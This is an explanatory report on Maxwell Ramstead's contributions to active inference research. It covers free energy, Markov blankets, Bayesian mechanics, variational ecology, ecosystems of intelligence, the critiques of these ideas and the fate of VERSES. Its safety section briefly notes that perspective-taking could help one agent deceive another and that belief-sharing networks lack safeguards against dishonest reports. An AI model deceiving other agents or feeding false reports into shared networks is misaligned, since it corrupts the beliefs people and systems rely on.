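# Maxwell Ramstead's influence on active inference research: the terms, their authors and their uptake in AI

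## Who is Maxwell Ramstead, and what is active inference?

Maxwell J. D. Ramstead is a philosopher and theorist who works on active inference, a mathematical account of how living and artificial agents perceive, learn and act. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, laid the theory's foundations. He was one of Ramstead's doctoral supervisors and became a frequent co-author. The University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* notice for September 2026 lists Ramstead as co-founder of Noumenal Labs, a machine intelligence company, and honorary research fellow at University College London.

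Four terms in active inference research come from, or caught on through, papers Ramstead co-wrote. "Variational ecology" extends the theory from single organisms to organisms together with the environments they shape. "Bayesian mechanics" is a family of mathematical theories for physical systems whose internal states look as if they encode beliefs about the outside. An "ecosystem of intelligence" is a network of human and artificial agents that share beliefs and models, and a "shared protention" is an anticipation of the near future that several agents hold in common. Each of the four papers has several authors, including Friston, so it is unclear how much Ramstead contributed to each term.

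### Surprisal, belief and free energy

In active inference, an agent receives observations but has no direct access to their causes. For example, someone who sees wet ground in the morning has to work out whether it rained. To do that, the agent needs a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes, including the agent's own actions, produce its observations. In the simplest case, the model has two parts. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each hidden state s before any observation. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of an observation o given that state. Multiplying them gives the joint probability p(o,s).

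If the chance of rain is 0.2, and the chance of wet ground is 0.9 with rain and 0.1 without it, then the overall chance of wet ground is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln p(o), not a feeling of being startled. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so wet ground has a surprisal of about 1.35 nats. Dry ground, with probability 0.74, has a surprisal of 0.30, and an observation with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* (Ramstead, Constant and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for the improbability of finding an organism in some sensory state.

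Bayes' rule gives the belief the agent should hold after seeing that the ground is wet. Rain and wet ground together have probability 0.18, and wet ground has a total probability of 0.26, so the exact posterior probability of rain is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69.

This calculation takes one line of arithmetic with two hidden states, but it is intractable in a realistic model because computing p(o) means summing over every combination of hidden causes. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* gives the example of a taster who, to get the probability of a citrusy aroma, would have to run through all possible combinations of grape variety, region, winemaking technique and chemistry. People recognise the smell much faster than that. An agent that cannot compute p(o) cannot compute the surprisal or the exact posterior either.

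The way round this is to start with some belief q(s), a probability distribution over the hidden states that the agent can adjust, and to score it with a quantity the agent can compute. That quantity is variational free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here s is the hidden state (rain or no rain), o is the observation (wet ground), q(s) is the agent's current belief, p(o,s) is the generative model, ln is the natural logarithm, and E_q is the average over hidden states, weighted by q. The formula does not require p(o).

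To see what the score measures, split the joint probability into p(s|o) × p(o), the exact posterior times the probability of the observation. The term ln p(o) does not depend on s, so it comes out of the average, and what remains is

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) || p(s|o)]

The first term is surprisal. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln q(s) − ln p(s|o) under q, which measures how far the belief is from the exact posterior. Because this divergence is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprisal. The two are equal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the belief matches the posterior.

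An agent that sees the wet ground and puts the probability of rain at 0.5 has a free energy of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.18) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.08), or about 1.43. If it keeps its prior of 0.2 instead, its free energy is higher, at 1.86. Raising the probability to 0.69 brings free energy to its minimum of 1.35, about 0.08 less than the agent has at 0.5.

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, split free energy another way, as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the distance between the belief and the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation. In the rain example, going from 50:50 to the exact posterior raises complexity from 0.22 to 0.57 but cuts inaccuracy from 1.20 to 0.78, so free energy falls overall. Friston and colleagues read this as a version of Occam's razor, in which a belief should change as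 far as the data justify and no further.

Machine-learning researchers also use this quantity, with its sign flipped, to train generative models, and call it the "evidence lower bound". Friston and colleagues add the proposal that the same quantity can serve for perception, learning and action. In perception, the agent adjusts its belief about the current state. In learning, it adjusts the model's parameters; here, it would revise the 0.9 and the 0.1 after many mornings.

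### What action adds

Perception alone cannot get below the floor of 1.35, because once the agent has seen wet ground, no change of belief makes wet ground more probable under its model. But the agent can walk onto a covered porch, where the ground is dry, and its next observation then has a surprisal of 0.30 under the same model. A fuller model would include the agent's own movements among the causes. In the 2019 paper, Ramstead and colleagues make the same distinction between internal states, which can improve the explanation of sensory input but cannot change it, and active states, which can change it.

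Active inference treats an agent's preferences as prior beliefs in its model, so that avoiding improbable states also means avoiding unpleasant ones. An animal that needs warmth has a model in which being warm is probable, so cold counts as surprising and the animal reduces surprisal by seeking warmth. The mathematics cannot show whether this is a discovery about motivation or only a convenient way to represent preferences.

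Because future observations have not arrived yet, the agent plans by scoring each possible course of action by its expected free energy. The lower the score, the more likely the agent is to take that course. Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, write the score in two equivalent forms. In the first, it is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent anticipates and those it prefers, and ambiguity is how imprecisely outcomes reflect their causes. In the second, the score is lower if the action is expected to yield information or preferred outcomes. Switching on the light in a dark room is the standard example of an action worth taking for the information alone.

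This gives the theory its account of curiosity and much of its appeal to people who design artificial agents. It also follows less directly from the earlier algebra than summaries tend to suggest. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) note in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that expected free energy, unlike variational free energy, is not a bound on surprisal.

### Markov blankets and the free energy principle

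In the rain example, we took the agent for granted. Friston first proposed the free energy principle as a theory of how the cortex responds, and then as a theory of the whole brain. It is now the much broader claim that anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimising variational free energy. This claim needs a definition of "distinct thing", which the Markov blanket provides.

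A Markov blanket is the set of states that separates a system's inside from its outside, so that each affects the other only through it. Friston and colleagues give an everyday case: air temperature acts directly on the skin but not on the internal organs. The full scheme has four kinds of state:

- Internal states belong to the thing itself.
- External states belong to its environment.
- Sensory states are the part of the blanket that external states influence and internal states do not. They carry influence inwards.
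- Active states are the part of the blanket that internal states influence and external states do not. They carry influence outwards.

The 2019 paper assigns a cell's internal states to its interior, its sensory states to the surface of its membrane, and its active states to structures such as the actin filaments beneath the membrane. The labels "sensory" and "active" describe only which variables depend on which, so something that does not sense or act in the ordinary sense can still have both kinds of state. The blanket is a boundary in the space of possible states, and it coincides with a physical boundary such as a membrane or skin only in some cases.

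The argument is then roughly that a thing that lasts keeps returning to a characteristic range of states, as a human body stays near 37 °C. Those are by definition its probable states, so staying within them keeps its surprisal low on average. If the thing also has a Markov blanket, one can read its internal states as encoding a belief q about the external states, and its internal and active states as changing in ways that reduce free energy. It then looks as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations and acting on the result. A "belief" here is a probability distribution, and having one doesn't require thought or awareness.

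The "as if" matters because Ramstead and colleagues deny, in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, that the principle is a metaphysical statement about what things really are. They start from a stipulated definition of a thing and derive how anything that fits it must behave. They also concede that in some of the more interesting cases the boundary is not strictly a Markov blanket, and they use a separate vocabulary of "weak" blankets for those.

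Friston compares the principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, from which one can derive equations of motion, and holds that neither can be falsified. On this view, only specific hypotheses can be tested, such as those about how neurons carry out inference. *Forced Friends*, a 2024 critique, rejects the comparison with Hamilton's principle. Even if one accepts the comparison, a successful model of a brain or a robot is much weaker evidence for the principle than for the model itself. The same applies to the frameworks that Ramstead and others have built on the principle. Ramstead himself acknowledges in a 2026 lecture abstract that in some respects the principle "has yet to live up to the hype".

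### From McGill to Noumenal Labs

Ramstead came to active inference from the philosophy of mind and cultural psychiatry. In *Have we lost our minds?* (2019), a doctoral thesis at McGill University in Montreal, Ramstead asks how to study systems made of other systems, as organs are made of cells, people of organs, and societies of people. Laurence Kirmayer, Ian Gold and Friston supervised the thesis. Ramstead first met Friston in May 2016 and did two internships with Friston's group in London.

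The thesis consists of four joint papers, along with a statement of who did what in each.

*Cultural affordances* (2016), which Ramstead wrote with Samuel Veissière and Kirmayer, is about how people absorb the norms of their culture through shared habits of attention. Ramstead did the initial conceptual work and wrote the first draft, partly from Veissière's notes. The title phrase came from Veissière, who used it in talks and seminars in 2014 and 2015.

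*Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018), which Ramstead wrote with Paul Badcock and Friston, proposed variational neuroethology, which describes living systems as Markov blankets nested within Markov blankets. Ramstead had the initial idea, planned the paper and wrote the first draft. Badcock helped with the concepts and Friston supplied the mathematics. *Physics of Life Reviews* published it with fourteen commentaries, some of them critical.

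Ramstead says that he and Axel Constant did the conceptual work for the variational ecology paper (2019), planned it and wrote the first draft together. He credits Badcock with helping on the concepts and Friston with helping on the theory and its formalisation.

The last of the four, *Multiscale integration* (2019), written with Michael Kirchhoff, Constant and Friston, argues that a mind has many nested boundaries and that the one that matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Ramstead worked out the argument and wrote the first draft, Kirchhoff and Constant contributed to the ideas and the text, and Friston checked the technical results.

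This is Ramstead's own account, in a document written to establish an original contribution. It is still fairly good evidence because it gives so much credit to others. Ramstead repeatedly brings the question, the argument and the first draft, sometimes with a partner, and Friston brings or checks the formalism.

Ramstead then moved into industry. When the AI company VERSES announced Friston as its Chief Scientist on 1 December 2022, it described its research lab as "directed by Dr. Maxwell Ramstead" (VERSES, 2022). By the time of a 2023 workshop on active inference, VERSES gave Ramstead's title as Senior Director of Research. Ramstead signed the papers for three of the four terms with a VERSES affiliation. The ecosystems paper lists that affiliation for all twenty of its authors.

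Ramstead still listed VERSES as an affiliation in March 2024, but by 16 February 2025 the affiliation was Noumenal Labs. *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the new company's design principles. Co-author Jason Fox had been chief technology officer at VERSES. Ramstead and colleagues want machine intelligence that extends human understanding without replacing people, and they think this requires "models grounded in the world that we inhabit, not mere word models". Their agents would have to discover for themselves how cause and effect work in the physical world. They give 3D world modelling and time series analysis as the practical uses.

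### Four papers and their authors

Ramstead and Friston are both on all four papers behind the terms, and Friston originated the principle the terms rest on. Being on every paper is therefore no more reason to credit the terms to Ramstead than to Friston. The order of names helps only a little. Ramstead is first author of one paper, shares first place on another where the order is alphabetical, is second of twenty on the third and last of six on the fourth. In many sciences the last place goes to a senior researcher who guided the work, but it does not show who thought of a phrase. Attribution of variational ecology can draw on the thesis statement, while attribution of the other terms has to rely more on the texts themselves and the earlier literature.

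- Variational ecology (December 2019): *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems*, by Ramstead, Constant, Badcock and Friston.
- Bayesian mechanics (May 2022, revised February 2023): *On Bayesian Mechanics*, by Ramstead and Dalton Sakthivadivel as equal first authors, then Heins, Koudahl, Millidge, Da Costa, Klein and Friston.
- Ecosystems of intelligence (December 2022): *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, by Friston, Ramstead and eighteen others.
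- Shared protentions (March 2024): *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, by Albarracin, Pitliya, St Clere Smithe, Friedman, Friston and Ramstead.

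## What do "variational ecology" and "Bayesian mechanics" mean, and who coined them?

"Variational ecology" comes from the 2019 paper that Ramstead and Axel Constant drafted together, so they most likely coined it. "Bayesian mechanics" is older than the paper Ramstead co-wrote about it, and its earliest known uses are in papers with Friston as an author.

### Blankets within blankets

Variational ecology began as a repair to variational neuroethology, which Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018) set out in *Answering Schrödinger's question*. They wanted one description that would fit living things of every size. In their account, a cell's surface is its Markov blanket, so cells influence one another only through their surfaces. An organ's Markov blanket is the outer layer of tissue between the cells inside and the rest of the body, and this layer consists of cells that have blankets of their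 own. The same reasoning applies to a whole body, and the paper extends it to cultures and species, with "Markov blankets all the way up, and all the way down".

Because the free energy principle applies to all organisms, it can't explain why beavers build dams and otters don't. The 2018 paper therefore adds four questions from Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour: what a trait is for, how it evolved, how it develops over a lifetime, and what mechanism produces it.

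Bruineberg and Hesp (2018), in *Beyond blanket terms*, and Laurence Kirmayer, one of Ramstead's thesis supervisors, questioned the step from bodies to societies in commentaries on the paper. As Ramstead and colleagues restated the objection in 2019, groups and societies may be too transient, or not robust enough, to have a Markov blanket, which requires statistical relations that hold steady over time. A cell has a membrane for as long as it lives, but the people in a queue at a bus stop can all change within ten minutes. Perhaps, then, the principle should apply only to organisms, and researchers should use other ideas to explain how organisms relate to their surroundings.

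In their reply, Ramstead and colleagues wrote that variational neuroethology offered a way to analyse nested systems, but conceded that it did not explain how large groups come to have Markov blankets of their own. One common reason to expect a blanket is that the parts of a system affect only their near neighbours. This reasoning works for molecules and cells, but much less well for people, who can affect each other from far away by telephone.

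### How one level becomes the next

The 2019 paper describes a procedure for building each level from the one below:

1. Record which states influence which.
2. Pick a cluster of closely connected states and treat them as internal. Their blanket consists of the states that influence them, the states they influence, and any other states that influence those. The cluster and its blanket together make one "particle".
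3. Repeat with the remaining states until every state belongs to a particle.
4. Drop the internal states, and replace each particle's blanket states with a few weighted averages that change slowly. These averages are the states of the next level up.

A small example shows why slow averages are enough. Suppose two blanket states, x₁ and x₂, pull each other strongly together while both drift back towards zero:

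dx₁/dt = −5x₁ + 4.9x₂

dx₂/dt = −5x₂ + 4.9x₁

Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the average of the two shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per second and the difference at 9.9 per second. After one second, about 90% of the average remains and almost none of the difference, so anyone watching on a slower timescale needs only the average.

The level above also determines a particle's role. In Ramstead and colleagues' example of a company, a receptionist who takes outside calls is a sensory state, a press officer is an active state, and an employee who deals only with other employees is an internal state.

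They also cite an earlier simulation in which eight identical cells arranged themselves into a target shape. Each cell had the same generative model, which predicted what a cell would sense and signal at each position. The cells moved until each had inferred its place, and the group's total free energy fell as the shape formed. So inference by individuals can produce order in a group, at least when a programmer has put the finished shape into every individual's model, which doesn't happen in societies.

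### The footpath in the park

The 2019 paper explains societies in terms of the environment. Biologists call it "niche construction" when organisms change their surroundings and so change the pressures on themselves and their descendants. Constant, Ramstead and three co-authors published a variational approach to niche construction in 2018. In this approach, organisms leave clear cues in their environment that save them some of the work of figuring out what to do.

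The main example is a "desire path", the dirt track that appears where people keep cutting across a park. A newcomer who doesn't know the neighbourhood can infer that the track leads to the far side. Following it wears the grass down a little more, which makes the track clearer for the next person. The track may last for years, even though the people using it keep changing.

Ramstead and colleagues then propose a Markov blanket for the niche. Its internal states are the physical features that organisms have altered, such as the bare earth, and its external states are the regularities in the walkers' behaviour. The blanket consists of "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's word for the possibilities for action that an environment offers. Walking on the grass counts as sensory for the niche because it carries influence from the people to the ground, while the visible chance to cut the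 corner counts as active because it carries influence back. Ramstead and colleagues take their account of affordances partly from work that Bruineberg, one of the critics, had co-written.

This deals fairly well with the turnover of people. People who use the path today don't need to have met those who made it, and an irrigation system can likewise coordinate farmers across generations.

But something can last a long time without having a Markov blanket. For the path to have one, the state of the ground and the habits of the walkers would have to be independent once we know the states of the blanket. If the park's managers hear about the shortcut and reseed the grass, the walkers' habits have affected the ground through something outside the blanket. We could add the managers to the blanket, and then the next exception, but the blanket would eventually just list everything that connects people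 to the ground.

The paper doesn't test this independence on any real niche. It says that affordances "can, in principle" define the partition. It also argues that a niche and its inhabitants must look like a free-energy-minimising system if they keep returning to a characteristic range of states. Whether societies do that is close to what the critics were asking. The reply therefore makes it plausible that groups with durable surroundings could have blankets, but it doesn't show that any do, and its case is much weaker for a crowd that leaves no trace.

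### Who first wrote "Bayesian mechanics"?

The phrase "Bayesian mechanics" goes back at least to March 2018, when *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception* (Linson, Clark and colleagues, 2018) used "Bayesian mechanics and active inference" as the caption of a diagram. Its four authors included Friston but not Ramstead. The variational ecology paper reprinted the diagram with the same caption.

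Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) turned the phrase "Bayesian mechanics" into the name of a theory. The monograph has sections on quantum mechanics for small things, statistical mechanics for "lots of little things" and classical mechanics for big things. It then adds Bayesian mechanics for "autonomous things", such as cells and brains, whose internal states affect their behaviour.

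Others soon took up the term "Bayesian mechanics". In December 2019, Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa and Friston used it as the title of a section of equations in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*. Kim (2021), in *Bayesian mechanics of perceptual inference and motor control in the brain*, used it for a theory of how the brain perceives and how it controls movement. Kim is a physicist at Chonnam National University in South Korea, so the term was already in use outside Friston's circle. Later that year, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, defined it as a description of systems in which the states inside a boundary appear to infer the states outside.

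Ramstead therefore didn't coin the term, and *On Bayesian Mechanics* doesn't suggest that he did. Its abstract introduces "a field of study that has emerged over the last decade". Ramstead and his colleagues surveyed and classified the existing work and explained how the field fits into physics.

That account distinguishes dynamics, mechanics and principles. Kepler's description of the planets' elliptical orbits is dynamics. Newton's laws, which explain those orbits, are mechanics. The principle of stationary action explains why laws of that form hold. Similarly, the free energy principle is supposed to yield Bayesian mechanics, which in turn yields equations for how a particular system behaves.

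### From internal states to beliefs

The central step in Bayesian mechanics is to interpret a physical state as a belief. Da Costa and colleagues show how this works when the states follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that stays the same over time.

One of their examples has one external state η, one blanket state b and one internal state μ, each varying around zero. The inverse of the states' covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2). The zeros in the corners mean that η and μ are independent once b is known, which is the Markov blanket condition. For any given b, the external and internal states both average −b/2, so if b is 2, both average −1.

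The "synchronisation map", σ, links these two averages:

σ(μ(b)) = η(b)

Here μ(b) and η(b) are the average internal and external states for a given b. The two averages are equal in this example, so σ leaves the number unchanged. In general, σ could stretch or flip the number, or map a pattern of neural activity to the position of an object.

Each internal state then gets a belief about the outside, a bell curve centred on σ(μ) with a variance of 0.5 in the example. When the internal state is at its average for the current b, this belief is exactly the posterior p(η|b), and free energy equals surprisal.

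The map doesn't exist if two blanket states correspond to the same average internal state but different average external states, because the average internal state then can't represent the difference. A thermometer that gave the same reading at 0 °C and 10 °C would have this problem.

A researcher calculates σ from the joint distribution of all the states, and nothing in the system has to calculate it. So we can't tell from the result alone whether a system uses its internal states as beliefs in any richer sense.

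Ramstead and colleagues sort the existing work into three kinds:

- Path-tracking deals with whole trajectories. Given the path that the sensory states take, the most likely internal and active paths look as if they predict the external one. This version doesn't assume that the system has settled into a steady state.
- Mode-tracking assumes a steady state, meaning that the overall probabilities of the system's states no longer change. The most probable external state, or "mode", still moves as conditions change, and the most probable internal state follows it.
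- Mode-matching also assumes a steady state, but the external mode has no dynamics of its own. The internal mode matches it and there is nothing further to follow, much as a statistician fits a line to a fixed set of data.

### The link with maximum entropy

The second half of *On Bayesian Mechanics* connects the free energy principle to the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes developed. His principle is to choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the known constraints. Entropy here is average surprisal, which measures how spread out a distribution is.

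Suppose the constraint is that some quantity J(x) has a fixed average, C. We maximise −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx while holding ∫ J(x) p(x) dx at C and the total probability at 1. With multipliers λ and α for the two constraints, the maximum satisfies

−ln p(x) − 1 − λJ(x) − α = 0

Solving for p gives

p(x) = exp(−λJ(x)) / Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms,

−ln p(x) = λJ(x) + ln Z

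So surprisal equals λJ plus a constant. For example, let x be body temperature in degrees Celsius and J its squared distance from 37. If J averages 0.25, p is a bell curve around 37 and λ is 2. Surprisal is then 2 nats higher at 38 degrees than at 37.

The result shows that two descriptions of a persisting thing carry the same information. The first is that it tends to avoid surprising states, and the second is that it is as disordered as its constraints allow. Ramstead and colleagues describe the first as the view from inside the system and the second as the view of an outside observer. They present this part as a review of existing results. Sakthivadivel had already argued in *Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) that a system with constraints looks as if it performs inference, and that this inference amounts to moving towards higher entropy.

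The derivation shows less than the surrounding discussion might suggest. Any distribution that is positive everywhere fits the formula if we set J equal to its surprisal and λ to 1, so we can't learn anything about a particular system from the form of the equation. We have to find J by studying the system. The derivation also doesn't include a Markov blanket or a synchronisation map, and both are needed to describe a system as having beliefs. Ramstead and colleagues also say that life is "statistically favoured as a vehicle for the second law" of thermodynamics, but this is a claim about physical entropy and needs a separate argument.

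### Are Markov blankets real boundaries?

Bruineberg returned to the subject with Krzysztof Dołęga, Joe Dewhurst and Manuel Baltieri in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for working with statistical models. If you know the variables in the blanket, the variables beyond it add no information about the one you care about. The four critics argue that the free energy literature moves from using this tool to claiming that blankets are physical boundaries around organisms and minds, which the tool's mathematics doesn't establish. They call the tool a "Pearl blanket" and the boundary a "Friston blanket".

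If rain wets the ground and the wet ground wets your shoes, the ground separates the rain from the shoes statistically, but that doesn't make it the shoes' sensory surface. Da Costa and colleagues give a stronger example, with equations of motion under which the internal and external states affect each other directly but are still independent given the blanket state.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* answers that the free energy principle is a modelling method and makes no claim about what things really are. Ramstead and colleagues also reject the charge that they mistake the map for the territory. They distinguish two levels of modelling, saying that scientists can best model a system by treating it as if it were itself modelling its environment. They add that the maximum-entropy version avoids some of the worries about Markov blankets, though it is harder to compute with.

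This is a good answer to the charge that the principle must rest on a confusion, but it also weakens the claim. If blankets belong to a method, variational ecology is a way to model a park and its walkers as two systems inferring each other, and we still need a reason to think that the model is better than its rivals. The same paper doesn't always keep to this modest reading. It says that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets", which sounds like a claim about what the world contains.

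*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) qualifies Friston's view that the principle can't be falsified, arguing that it may be falsifiable insofar as its assumptions refer to a specific class of real systems. That seems right to the extent that one can check whether a given cell or brain meets those assumptions.

### How many systems meet the assumptions?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested whether the Markov blanket condition and the required restrictions on a system's flow hold in linear systems with random noise, which are among the simplest available. The conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters, and only in systems without the asymmetry between perception and action that one would expect in a living thing. Another problem was the step from physics to inference, which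 treats the motion of the average state as if it were the average of the states' motions. The two generally differ, even in linear systems.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted the results but denied that they undermine the principle. *On Bayesian Mechanics* gives a longer reply, and its eight authors include Beren Millidge, one of the four critics. The paper agrees that blankets are rare in small systems such as a few coupled springs, but cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket in a sparsely connected system approaches one as the system grows. It argues that most physical systems are large, since even a teaspoon of water has about 10²³ molecules.

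The proof covers a broad class of randomly generated systems and relies on a weakened version of the blanket condition. It may well hold for brains, but neurons aren't connected at random. Finding blankets nearly everywhere also makes them less useful for picking out organisms, minds or societies. For example, it isn't obvious what lasting "thing" one should expect to find in a teaspoon of water.

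Ramstead and colleagues say that the only inference the linear systems do is mode-matching. Their external mode doesn't move, so describing them in terms of free energy reveals nothing interesting. Ramstead and colleagues accept that the principle also covers stones, and they count this in its favour because living things then obey the same physics as everything else. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) try to recover the distinction between the two by sorting particles into kinds, including "strange" particles that look as if they infer their own actions.

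Path-tracking does not assume a steady state, so it avoids some of the criticism. But Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that it does not describe the specific form of a system's motion. The steady-state versions are more informative but apply to fewer systems, and how many fewer "is still being debated", they write.

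## What do "ecosystems of intelligence" and "shared protentions" propose for AI?

In December 2022, Friston, Ramstead and eighteen co-authors proposed that advanced AI should develop as a network of people and machines that exchange beliefs, instead of as one very capable system. They call the network an ecosystem of intelligence and what emerges from it "shared intelligence". Their white paper sets out a research programme for the following decade, and a journal version appeared in 2024. "Shared protentions", also from 2024, is a more abstract attempt to explain what it means for members of a group to anticipate the same thing.

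### Intelligence as evidence for one's own model

Friston and colleagues define intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a generative model of the world one senses. They call this "self-evidencing", a term they take from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. Evidence here is the probability of an observation under the model, so more evidence means lower surprisal.

An agent could collect plenty of evidence by staying where nothing unexpected happens. Curiosity is supposed to prevent this, because expected free energy favours actions that yield information. Friston and colleagues suggest that AI will be closer to genuine intelligence when it asks us questions on its own initiative. But asking questions is easy to imitate, so we would also want to know whether the answers change what the system does.

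Friston and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward, as a special case. Such an agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, the reward, and almost no preferences about anything else. They want agents with many preferences of different strengths, like a person who strongly prefers not to be eaten and mildly prefers coffee to tea.

The white paper's definition covers everything "from rocks to rockstars". According to a footnote, the inside of a rock "knows" that its surroundings are well below the rock's melting point. More elaborate systems can represent more of their surroundings, but the white paper has no scale for comparing two AI systems.

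### How agents would pass beliefs to one another

The white paper's main example is a dark room with an elephant in it. Someone alone in the room feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and works out what the animal is. Six people spread around the room identify it sooner by telling each other what they feel, provided they share an idea of what a trunk is and a word for it.

Some made-up numbers show the gain. Suppose the animal is either an elephant or a horse, with equal probability. One person feels a leg that has probability 0.8 if it's an elephant and 0.2 if it's a horse. Another feels skin with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. On their own, they would put the probability of an elephant at 0.8 and 0.9. Together, if the observations are independent given the animal, they get

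0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97

A factor graph is a diagram of this kind of multiplication. Its nodes are the factors of a generative model, and its connections carry messages that summarise what each node implies. Friston and colleagues imagine a vast factor graph divided into smaller graphs, one for each agent. Messages within an agent's graph update its beliefs, and messages between graphs are communication. Two agents can communicate about the factors they share, such as what an object is or where it is.

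Each message needs to include the probabilities, a label for the factor they concern, and where they came from. An agent would listen to the messages it expects to be most informative, and Friston and colleagues call the problem of choosing them solved "in principle".

It seems much less solved once agents can be wrong or dishonest, since a false report can look very informative. Repeated reports are also a problem. If the second person's report about the skin comes back through a third person and the group counts it as new, the probability of an elephant rises from 0.97 to 0.997, although nobody has touched anything else. A network with many loops has to prevent this. The white paper mentions that agents who prefer certain partners can form echo chambers, but it doesn't specify a safeguard against false reports or double counting.

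*Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which Ramstead co-wrote, simulated belief passing on a small scale. Three agents watch for a moving subject, and each sees about a third of the horizon. They can't see motion, so they have to infer it from successive positions. Each agent hears the others report where the subject is, whether it is near or far, and whether it is friendly. The modellers specified how beliefs correspond to reports, and separately examined how that correspondence could emerge. An open network of devices from different makers would have to establish it first.

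### The stages of development

Friston and colleagues call the AI of their time stage S0, or "systemic" intelligence, which learns to map inputs to outputs so as to optimise some value. They then propose four further stages:

| Stage | What it involves | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Sentient | Acting to gain information and preferred outcomes | Established | 6 months |
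| S2: Sophisticated | Planning by asking "what will I know if I do this?" | Established | 1 year |
| S3: Sympathetic | Taking the perspective of users and other AI | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4: Shared | Collective intelligence from a network of people and machines | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" means responsive to sensory impressions here, and Friston and colleagues say explicitly that they don't mean conscious.

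"Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" equates S2 with what people usually call artificial general intelligence, and S4 roughly with superintelligence. But it cites a 2017 paper on message passing in the brain as proof of principle for S2. Taken literally, this would mean that someone had demonstrated the principle of artificial general intelligence by 2017. The stages make more sense as a classification of what an agent reasons about than as a measure of how many tasks it can do, or how well.

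The timeframes are hard to check for the same reason. S3 was due by January 2026, even counting from the January 2024 revision, but the roadmap has no test for whether a system has reached it.

### Safety, transparency and the place of people

Friston and colleagues expect their systems to be easier to inspect than today's "black boxes". An agent with explicit states can report its beliefs and its confidence in them, and an auditor can retrace its inferences and look for bias. This is plausible for the rain model, which has two states with obvious names. A large model that learns its own states may have thousands without names, and Friston and colleagues don't test such a model in the white paper.

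Both papers treat alignment, the problem of making an AI's values fit ours, as part of a wider question about whether agents can understand each other's perspectives. Such understanding probably helps agents cooperate, but it can also help one agent deceive another. An agent in this framework acts on its preferences, so its safety depends heavily on what those preferences are. The white paper doesn't explain who would set them or how anyone would check them. It does acknowledge that a network could settle into something like a predator–prey relationship, or lose its diversity of views.

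People are "integral participants" in the proposed ecosystem. Friston and colleagues argue that its design requires it to protect individuality, because each person has had different experiences and knows something nobody else does. This is a reason to keep people involved as sources of information, so it would be a much weaker reason to protect someone whose knowledge the network already had.

They concede more on bias and power, accepting that discriminatory data will produce unfair systems whatever the technology, and that regulation and social policy will probably have to deal with this. They are more optimistic about energy, suggesting that belief updating could run without today's costly graphics processors, but they report no measurements.

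### What became of the protocol and the company

Friston and colleagues argued in 2022 that the first step is a shared modelling language and a transaction protocol. They said AI systems had no common high-level language except human languages, which might need modification to suit machines. The modelling language would describe objects and places in a common format, and the protocol would govern how agents exchange information about them.

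VERSES had a commercial interest in this proposal. It fully funded the white paper, which recommended starting with a protocol that people at the company were already developing. The white paper refers to the "Spatial Web" working group at the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. Gabriel René, the white paper's last author, chaired that group. The proposal may still be sound, but the white paper doesn't compare the protocol with any rival.

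VERSES AI's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* names the two parts as the Hyperspace Modeling Language and the Hyperspace Transaction Protocol. IEEE (2025) lists the resulting standard, 2874-2025, as active and dates its board approval to 28 May 2025. The standard's content is identical to that of a Spatial Web Foundation document. The shared protentions paper lists the foundation and VERSES on the same affiliation line.

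The standard includes a format for describing objects and activities, a way to request data about things in a given area, credentials that control access, and contracts that people and machines can read. A delivery drone might use the standard to find out what is in a building and whether it may enter. IEEE's summary doesn't mention probabilities or beliefs, so the standard seems more like a system of addresses and permissions than the belief passing in the white paper.

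VERSES AI's *VERSES Monthly Newsletter June 2025* (2025) reported the commercial launch of Genius, a platform for business predictions and decisions. Later that year, the company announced new financing together with staff cuts, according to headlines in its *Featured Content*.

On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it intended to end its AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. The stock exchange Cboe Canada suspended trading in the company's shares at the close of the next day and began reviewing the listing. Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) put the company's market value at about C$3.7 million. These events left the eight-year plan without its original sponsor, but they aren't much evidence against active inference, since companies fail for many reasons.

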